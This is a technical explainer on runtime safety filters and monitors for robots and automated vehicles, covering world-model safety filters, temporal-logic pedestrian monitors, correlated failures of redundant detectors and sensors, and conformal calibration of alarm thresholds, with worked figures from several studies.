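The ACoFi experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

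| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under fallback control | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.1, ACoFi had a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and reached about 30% fewer goals. Most of the lost goals came from using a filter at all. The unsafe-step count is less convincing than it looks, because it counts the steps on which the learned V fell below the limit. If V is too high somewhere, neither ACoFi nor the count will reveal the error.

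### Comparing the prediction with the next image

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case in which both signals fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch that makes the car 1.5 times as fast. This is a concept shift, since the same action in the same place now has a different result. The ensemble's disagreement was roughly the same inside the patch as outside and stayed below the UNISafe threshold until the car hit an obstacle. All the ensemble's members had been trained on drives at normal speed, so their predictions agreed on the wrong position.

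ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The old and updated estimates both came from a value function trained on the wrong speed, and the updated estimate showed the car getting safer. The threshold therefore didn't change, and this car crashed too.

The prediction error, by contrast, jumped as soon as the car entered the patch. The world model had predicted one latent state, and the encoder computed a different one from the next image:

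e = distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image

Cao and Bansal's filter keeps a record of recent values of this error and derives a radius q from them, using the same kind of adaptive rule that ACoFi uses for its margin. It then searches for the lowest V among all latent states within q of the next predicted state by following the slope of V downhill. The override rule uses this pessimistic value in place of V.

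Suppose V at the predicted state is 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and V falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.4, the pessimistic value is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38, which is above the threshold, so the robot carries out the proposed action. If the errors grow and the radius rises to 1.5, the pessimistic value for the same predicted state is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and the filter intervenes.

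A very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to any real situation, so the researchers cap it at a value calibrated on held-out runs. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has no record of errors yet, and it shrinks if the predictions are accurate. In the slippery patch, the radius grew early enough for the fallback controller to steer the car away from the obstacle.

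### Tests with delayed images and a thrown tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by feeding it old images or changing the time between its steps. Under these disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. It classified so many states as unfamiliar that the fallback controller kept taking over. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. More tasks went unfinished than before the disturbance, partly because the main controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

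In the hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers recorded 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions, then replayed the same commands with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A failed throw counts as rescued if the filter prevents the tomato from landing outside the bin.

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
| As in training | Many with all four filters |
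| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe, few with the plain filter and ACoFi |
| Delayed images | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter, at most half as many with any other |

The delayed images were ten steps old, or two thirds of a second at the robot's 15 steps per second. Each old image looked ordinary, and in the run shown in detail, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold. But the images no longer matched the commands the robot was carrying out, so the prediction error stayed high and rose sharply as the dustpan tilted. This is good evidence that the prediction error detects faults that the other signals miss, though with 20 failed throws per condition, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The replays also favoured UNISafe somewhat, since a fixed sequence of commands cannot stall as the simulated arm did.

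Cao and Bansal admit that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The filter can measure the error only after the robot has acted and the next image has arrived, so it may respond too late if the first mistake cannot be undone. The search also lengthens each step to about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this is still within the 67 milliseconds available.

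The paper proves a theorem about how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the guarantee is weak. With the settings used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the fraction of steps in which the error exceeds the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%. The theorem also assumes that runs in operation resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can violate this assumption if its rescue manoeuvres do not appear in the calibration runs.

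The prediction error also cannot reveal a danger that the camera does not show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that cannot tell the temperature of a pan from ordinary colour images. The predicted and observed states could then match perfectly while the pan overheats. The paper also describes failures that the robot can see once they happen but cannot predict. For example, a robot that cannot see whether a bottle is full cannot predict whether tilting it will cause a spill.

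### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

When an outcome depends on something a world model cannot observe, the model can at best predict several possibilities, and the plain filter averages their values. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = 1 in 70% of cases and to a failure state with V = −1 in the other 30%. The average is 0.4, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 allows the action even though it fails 30% of the time.

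Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train the filter against the worst plausible outcome instead. During training, a second network alters the world model's predictions to make V as low as possible. To keep the altered predictions plausible, the method limits how far they can move from the originals and how unlikely the resulting state can be under a density model. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate both limits on held-out runs.

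The method, called LUCID, was tested on two versions of the simulated car. In one, the steering randomly reverses, and in the other, random pushes move the car off course. A state counts as unsafe if the worst possible disturbance would cause a collision.

| Filter | Misses, reversed steering | False alarms, reversed steering | Misses, random pushes | False alarms, random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
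| Plain | 13.0% | 0.6% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 75.9% |

Without the familiarity limit (last row), the second network finds absurd predictions in which almost any action ends in a crash. The results were similar when a simulated arm had to slide one block onto another while the friction and weight varied. LUCID reduced failures from 54% to 19%, whereas the plain filter left them at 54%. Without the familiarity limit, the arm never completed the task. On a real arm that served a fried egg from spatulas with different surfaces, LUCID lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

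LUCID prepares the filter for variation that the recordings contain. The LUCID paper states that the benefit depends on the real outcome lying within the calibrated limits. A slippery patch that never appeared in training could produce an outcome outside those limits, and LUCID has no mechanism to detect this during operation.

### How many safe actions a filter has to block

Each of these methods improves safety by intervening more often. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies how much of this extra intervention is due to the encoder. If the encoder gives a safe and a dangerous situation the same latent state, every filter that works on that state must treat them alike, so it can catch the danger only by blocking the safe action too.

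To measure this, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions with known outcomes into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose 60 of the 100 safe actions in a recording share a cell with a dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell can catch every dangerous action only by blocking every cell that contains one, which also blocks those 60 safe actions. The overlap of 60% is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can block without missing a dangerous action in the recording.

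The researchers compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changed between episodes and was visible only in the camera images. For each design, they trained a classifier on the latent state and set its threshold to miss 2% of dangerous actions. The goals in the last column are those the ball could reach without passing the block.

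| Design | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | All dangers missed | Block dangers missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder was clearly the best. The ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but the share of episodes ending in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share ending in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, but largely by stopping the ball before it had moved far.

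The overlap is more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting how many safe actions a filter will block. It depends on the size of the cells, and dividing the latent states into twice as many cells lowered it to 84–86% for the unchanged world model and 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also distinguish situations within a cell, which is why the filter on the unchanged world model blocked 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

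The misses involving the block matter most for a safety claim. To test whether each encoder retained information about the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter built on the unchanged world model gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, because its encoder had discarded that information. The filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in 86% of the pairs.

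The filter that could not detect the block still met its 2% target, because most dangers in the test came from walls. Its miss rate for block dangers was about eight times its overall rate. If the same filter ran in a maze with more blocks and fewer walls, its overall miss rate would rise towards 15%.

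## Checks that use independent evidence, and failures that coincide

The maze filter could not avoid the block because its encoder had discarded the block's position, and no adjustment to the filter could recover it. A check can overcome this limit by using evidence from another source, such as knowledge of how objects behave over time, a separately trained network or a second sensor. The benefit depends on how good that evidence is when the main function fails, and those cases are often difficult for the check too.

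### Rules over time

A pedestrian who is in view now will almost certainly still be in view a tenth of a second later. A monitor can therefore compare a detector's output across successive frames and raise an alarm if a tracked pedestrian vanishes from the output while still within the camera's range. Engineers can write this rule by hand, without training data.

FAME, the pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang tested in the CARLA simulator, works this way. Its rules are in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. One of their examples is:

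G( (distance < 30 m and label = pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1 s] (confidence > 0.8) )

G means "at all times" and F[0, 0.1 s] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program translates formulas like this into code that stores recent frames and counts how many meet the condition.

In one drive, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. The experiment's rule allowed low confidence in at most a tenth of the frames, so three low-confidence frames violate the rule if the pedestrian is in range for fewer than 30 frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

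FAME gave no false alarms in the 100 ordinary drives, though its true false-alarm rate could still be a few per cent. Yang and Wang attribute the absence of false alarms to having tuned the thresholds and time windows on both ordinary and difficult data.

The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures in the difficult drives, but this score is harder to interpret because the same rule defined the failures and triggered the alarms. A monitor that evaluates the same formula on the same data will catch every failure, so a score of 31 out of 31 would mainly have confirmed that the code was correct. The two misses presumably arose because the simulator had the object's true label, "pedestrian", while the monitor had only the detector's label, such as "statue". To address this, Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the detector must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. A car on the road could not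 evaluate that rule, because it does not have the true label.

A missed pedestrian is even harder to catch if the detector never reports them at all, because the formula above counts as satisfied when no object is labelled "pedestrian". FAME caught the failure in the glare drive because the detector had tracked the pedestrian before the car turned into the sun. If the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a van during the glare, there would have been no track to lose. Both of FAME's misses were mislabelled pedestrians, so either no pedestrian went undetected for a whole drive or the failure count left such drives out. Rules over time detect inconsistencies between frames, so they miss an error that stays the same from the first frame to the last.

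### Features from a separately trained model

A network trained on different data may respond to something that the detector ignores. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses this idea to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 misses a person. The second network is DINO, a vision foundation model trained on images without human labels.

They labelled an image as unsafe if the detector missed even one person in it. One encoder combines the detector's internal features with DINO's and condenses them into a list a of 64 numbers, and another condenses DINO's features alone into a list b of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

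safety score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Training makes the lists point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. In operation, a score below 0.843 raises an alarm. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near 0, so the researchers argue that an input the networks can't interpret should raise an alarm by default. But unfamiliar images do not produce random features. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, had almost the same features as cats.

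The researchers trained the check on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes, and set the threshold so that the check rejected 5% of the safe validation images. They then measured what share of the people in the accepted images the detector found. The third column gives the best result among several OOD scores.

| Images | No check | Best OOD score | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
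| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Average of six changed collections | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the check more than halved the share of people missed in accepted images, from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, it lowered the share only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The weather result matters most for a vehicle because the other changed collections consist of cartoons, paintings, tattoos and similar images. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and changed images, but its results for the changed collections average 34.2%.

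The check's ranking of images degraded less, with an AUROC of 0.929 on ordinary photographs and 0.803 on the changed collections. Part of the problem may therefore be the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary photographs and did not adjust.

It is also unclear how much DINO contributes, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not test a predictor trained with the same labels on the detector's features alone. A predictor that used those labels and only DINO's features reached 69.1% on ordinary photographs, so the detector's own features matter. The two networks also share a camera, so if glare turns a pedestrian into a white patch, both receive it.

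### A second sensor

LiDAR measures distances with its own laser pulses, so it can detect a pedestrian in the dark. A check can raise an alarm when the LiDAR detects an object where the camera network detects only empty road.

Different sensors can still fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and LiDAR overlook, because the software for each sometimes has difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. The paper concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce, but not entirely eliminate, shared causes of poor performance.

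*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes independence as a reasonable assumption for some isolated conditions, such as direct sunlight that blinds the camera while the radar still measures distances. The assumption can fail when a software fault freezes or delays sensor data before the system combines it. It can also fail when bad conditions coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor, since the symptoms may look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

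### What glare does to the arithmetic

Suppose the main function and the check are both pedestrian detectors, and the check raises an alarm when it finds a pedestrian the main function missed. The figures below are invented. In every row except the bottom one, the two detectors fail independently, so the last column is the product of the two before it. The bottom row averages each column over all encounters with pedestrians.

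| Condition | Share of encounters | Main function misses | Check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 1% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| No glare | 99% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.0025% |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.0995% | 5.55% | 0.0325% |

About 32 in 100,000 encounters end in silent failure, and 30 of those 32 happen in glare. This is nearly six times the estimate of about 5.5 obtained by multiplying the two averages, 0.0995% × 5.55%. The check overlooks 5.55% of all pedestrians but 33% of those the main function has missed, and its miss rate is the 33%.

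The averages are also a poor guide to what needs fixing. If engineers halve the check's misses in ordinary light, its average miss rate falls from 5.55% to about 3.1%, but silent failures fall only from 32 to 31 in 100,000. If they halve its misses in glare instead, the average barely changes, to 5.25%, but silent failures fall to about 17 in 100,000.

### How often cameras and LiDAR miss the same object

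In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table gives each detector's miss rate, calculated from the paper's results, and the product of the two rates, which is how often both would miss an object if their failures were independent.

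| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Within 10 metres, the LiDAR detector missed 16% of all objects but 28% of those that the camera detector had missed. Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, which explains some of the overlap in the bottom row. But in every distance band the measured figure exceeds the one expected if the detectors failed independently, so other factors must also affect both sensors. Object type is probably one, since both detectors missed 46% of bicycles but only 23% of cars.

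Each detector also finds objects that the other misses. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, which return few laser points, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Of all objects, 22.4% were missed by the camera detector but found by the LiDAR detector, which is a large benefit even though the failures are dependent.

The miss rates are high partly because an object counted as missed if its predicted position was too far off. Cao and colleagues did not analyse lighting or weather, so their results do not show whether the overlap grows in glare or fog.

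### Why independently written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If each version failed once in 1,000 runs and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million runs.

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly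 tested reference version.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and all were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight independent failures on the same input anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 0.02%. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

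In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical explanation. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written for the task fails on input x, a measure of how difficult that input is. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is then:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 10% of the hard inputs, and neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

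Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that different inputs may be difficult for each. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result for two programs, or channels, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the glare example, the product contributes 5.5 silent failures in 100,000 and the covariance contributes 27. If the check instead used a sensor that missed only 1% of pedestrians in glare, and still 5% otherwise, the covariance would be negative. The silent failure rate would then be 3.0 in 100,000, compared with 4.9 from multiplying the averages. A check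 can therefore do better than one that fails independently of the main function, if it is more reliable on the inputs where the main function is weak.

The covariance is hard to measure even when the formula is known. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low.

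### Shared errors between vision models

Different people wrote the programs in the 1984 experiment, but vision networks may have even more in common because developers often reuse the same designs and training images. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how often detectors make the same errors on images from the CARLA simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections.

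The table shows the errors that YOLOv8n, a small version of YOLOv8, had in common with each of four other detectors. The last column gives the highest share of objects that both detectors could get wrong if their errors were independent, calculated from the share that at least one got wrong and the share that both got wrong.

| Second detector | Shared errors | Maximum if independent |
|---|---|---|
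| YOLOv5n, same family | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv11n, same family | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| RT-DETR, different design | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS, different design | 7.8% | 3.0% |

YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects, so a second detector from the same family removed only about a fifth to a quarter of its errors. FCOS removed considerably more, but it and YOLOv8n still shared over twice as many errors as they would if their errors were independent. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of a second detector, because its own false detections add to the total number of objects without adding to the shared errors, which lowers the percentage of shared errors.

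When YOLOv8n ran on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart, it was wrong in all five views on 9.7% of objects. Adding a second model, FCOS, on a single camera worked better than adding cameras. The comparison slightly favours FCOS, because Nagao and Machida evaluated the extra cameras on the objects visible from the central one.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The paper estimated that the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. A panel of such models could therefore agree on a wrong answer far more often than the same number of independent models would.

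### A check that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby identify one case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They consider a system that stays safe if either of two channels works. Channel A is complex and occasionally fails. Channel B is simple enough that its engineers can plausibly claim it has no fault that would ever cause a critical failure, a property Littlewood and Rushby call perfection.

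The work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor.

The argument replaces the probability that B fails on a demand with the probability that B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

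If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. A failure of A suggests that the current demand is difficult, but whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so the two probabilities multiply. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands.

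The formula assumes that the two probabilities are known, but assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C for causes common to both channels, including shared sensors. The result is approximately C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which would double the bound in the example.

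Shared sensor processing can be dangerous. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from data on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Airbus uses diverse software for flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

The argument does not help with a learned check that has a known miss rate, because such a check is certainly imperfect. The second probability is therefore 1, and the bound is the failure rate of the main function. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but a check that misses several per cent of dangerous cases is far from quasi-perfect.

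A handwritten monitor such as FAME is a better candidate for perfection, but correct code would not be enough to make it perfect, because Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, whatever the specification requires. FAME could implement its rule correctly and still miss the pedestrian labelled as a statue.

### How training the main function changes the miss rate

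Even a handwritten check with its own sensor can become less effective when engineers improve the main function. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, where a neural network drove the car and a monitor used LiDAR to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles ahead. The monitor triggered emergency braking if a crash seemed imminent. They saved five versions of the network as training progressed and ran each in 2,400 scenarios.

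They first recorded each drive without the monitor, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the drives that had ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, to see which of a particular version's crashes it could prevent. A crash that happened despite braking counted as a failure of the monitor, so its miss rate here includes late or insufficient braking as well as missing alarms.

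The table compares the second saved version of the network with the fifth, which had more training. Crashes are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor | Monitor's miss rate | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
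| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the later version crashed less often than the earlier one on its own but more often with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes on its own and 18% more with the monitor. Further training had mostly eliminated crashes that the monitor could already prevent. Assuming that the monitor's miss rate had stayed the same would have led to a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average for the later version with the monitor, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

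The experiment does not show how common this effect is, because the simulated car was far worse than any real one and the versions came from a single training run. The replays also left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, and it is convincing proof of that.

The glare example shows why improving the main function can have so little effect on the complete system. Suppose engineers retrain the main function and halve its misses in ordinary light, but not in glare. Its total misses fall by 25%, but silent failures fall by only 4%, because nearly all of them happen in glare. The check's miss rate rises from 33% to 42%, although the check has not changed. Retraining would make silent failures more frequent, as in the simulation, only if it also introduced new errors that the check misses.

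Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the main function and the monitor together after every change to the learned component. This is much more work than testing each part once. The assessment depends on failures of the current version, and collecting enough of them takes longer the better that version is.

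## Setting the alarm threshold to bound missed failures

Engineers who have recorded a few dozen dangerous cases can use conformal prediction to choose the alarm threshold. The method ranks the scores that the check gives those cases and uses the ranking to set a threshold that limits the probability of missing the next dangerous case. The limit holds however good or bad the score is, but the probability is averaged over the possible sets of recorded cases. Many published guarantees that use the same method limit false alarms instead of misses.

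### The ranking argument

Suppose engineers have recorded N cases in which a machine was in danger, and used none of them to train the check. They run the check on each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest, where a higher score means a more suspicious case. They then pick a rank k and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, so that the check raises an alarm for any score at or above it.

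Now a new dangerous case arrives. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the N recorded cases and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The check misses the new case only if its score falls below the k-th lowest recorded score, so it has to take one of the k lowest places. Therefore:

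P(miss) ≤ k / (N + 1)

If no two scores can tie, the two sides are equal. For example, suppose four dangerous cases scored 0.42, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.90, and the engineers set the threshold at 0.42. The check misses a fifth case only if it has the lowest score of the five, which has probability 1/5.

To enforce a chosen level ε, engineers take the largest whole number k that does not exceed ε(N + 1). If k is zero, no recorded score is low enough to be the threshold, and the check has to raise an alarm every time. The smallest level that N cases can enforce with a useful threshold is therefore 1/(N + 1), which is 20% for four cases, 3.2% for 30 and 1% for 99.

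The proof uses only the order of the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the guarantee therefore holds even if the scores are random noise, although the output is then useless. More generally, conformal prediction outputs the set of labels that the calibration data do not rule out. A warning system is a special case that raises an alarm whenever "unsafe" is in the set.

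### Driver alerts and robot grasps

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this argument to warning systems in work they first released in 2021. They call a warning system ε-safe if

P(alarm | f(Z) < f₀) ≥ 1 − ε

Here Z is what will happen if nobody intervenes, f(Z) measures how safe that is, for example by the distance to the nearest car, and f₀ is the limit below which the situation counts as unsafe. The check cannot observe Z in advance, so it scores a prediction of Z instead.

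In the driver-alert experiment, an existing network predicted how nearby road users would move. The experiment used two collections of real driving scenes, nuScenes and a larger one from Lyft. It included only one trajectory per scene because trajectories from the same scene are related. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within its limit, and the false-alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%.

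Their limit, ε + 1/(N + 1), is slightly looser than the one above because their algorithm rounds the rank up instead of down. With ε set to 5% and N = 50 unsafe examples, the limit is about 7%. To guarantee 5%, engineers would have to set ε to about 3%.

The second experiment used a network that estimates whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the check missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the miss rate still met its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

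A shortage of unsafe cases also causes false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only the ranking of scores and limits the miss rate to ε for every possible distribution, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (N + 1)ε, where N is the number of unsafe cases. With 30 unsafe cases and a target miss rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate is at least 69%, even if the score separates safe from unsafe cases perfectly.

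The calibration ignores safe cases, so label shift does not affect the limit. The researchers confirmed this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data. They also pooled and shuffled all their data before splitting it, which made the calibration and test cases exchangeable. The experiments therefore confirm that the method works when the cases are exchangeable, but they do not test whether that assumption holds for a car in a new city.

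### Learning danger from 25 failed flights

Luo and colleagues needed a formula for what counts as unsafe. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, replace the formula with a person who watches simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe. The last state of each stopped flight becomes a recorded unsafe case. For a new state, the check computes

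difference = squared distance to the nearest unsafe state − squared distance to the nearest safe state

A low difference indicates danger, so the check raises an alarm if it is at or below a threshold r. To set r, the researchers compute the same difference for each unsafe state, choosing neighbours only from the other unsafe states, and rank the results. With 25 unsafe states and a target miss rate of 20%, r is the fifth-highest value, and the limit on the miss rate is 5/26, or 19.2%. The lowest limit this method can guarantee with 25 unsafe states is 1/26, or 3.8%.

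This procedure uses the same 25 states to build the check and to calibrate it, which would normally invalidate the argument. A strict version would include the new state among the possible neighbours of each old one. Leaving it out can only increase the old states' distances, and therefore r, so the check may raise more alarms but won't miss more failures.

In one simulation, the drone's controller did not know about four obstacles, and 52% of its flights crashed. The researchers calibrated the check on 25 crashes to miss at most 20% of crashes on average, so on average at most 10.4% of all flights (0.2 × 52%) should crash without an alarm. They then ran 50 test flights, stopping each at the first alarm, and none crashed. They also repeated the calibration 20 times, testing each on 500 flights, and the average rate of crashes without an alarm stayed within the limit for every target they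 tried. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided drone and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. A check calibrated on 30 of those flights kept its average miss rate below the target.

The limit applies to whole flights because the check misses a flight only if it stays silent at every step, which cannot be more likely than silence at the last step alone. However, an alarm at the moment of failure counts as a success, even if it comes too late to help. A follow-up, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025), calibrates on the state 0.25 seconds before each failure, so that any later alarm counts as a miss, though this still leaves a pilot very little time to react. In tests on a simulated rudder manoeuvre, with 50 unsafe runs for each calibration, the average miss rate stayed below the target.

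The guarantee covers flights by the original controller. When Feldman, Vincent and colleagues made the drone's controller avoid the suspected unsafe region at all times, 32% of flights still crashed, mostly near the corners of obstacles. The calibration flights did not represent this kind of crash. Switching to a backup controller only after an alarm lowered the crash rate to 14%.

### Fire alarms and the failures behind an average

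*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) applies the ranking rule to two publicly available networks that detect fire and smoke in camera images. An image's score is the network's highest confidence in any fire or smoke it detects. The paper sets each threshold on half of the test images, measures the results on the other half, and averages them over 200 random splits.

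| | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Misses, calibrated for 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| False alarms, calibrated for 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Misses, calibrated for 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False alarms, calibrated for 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

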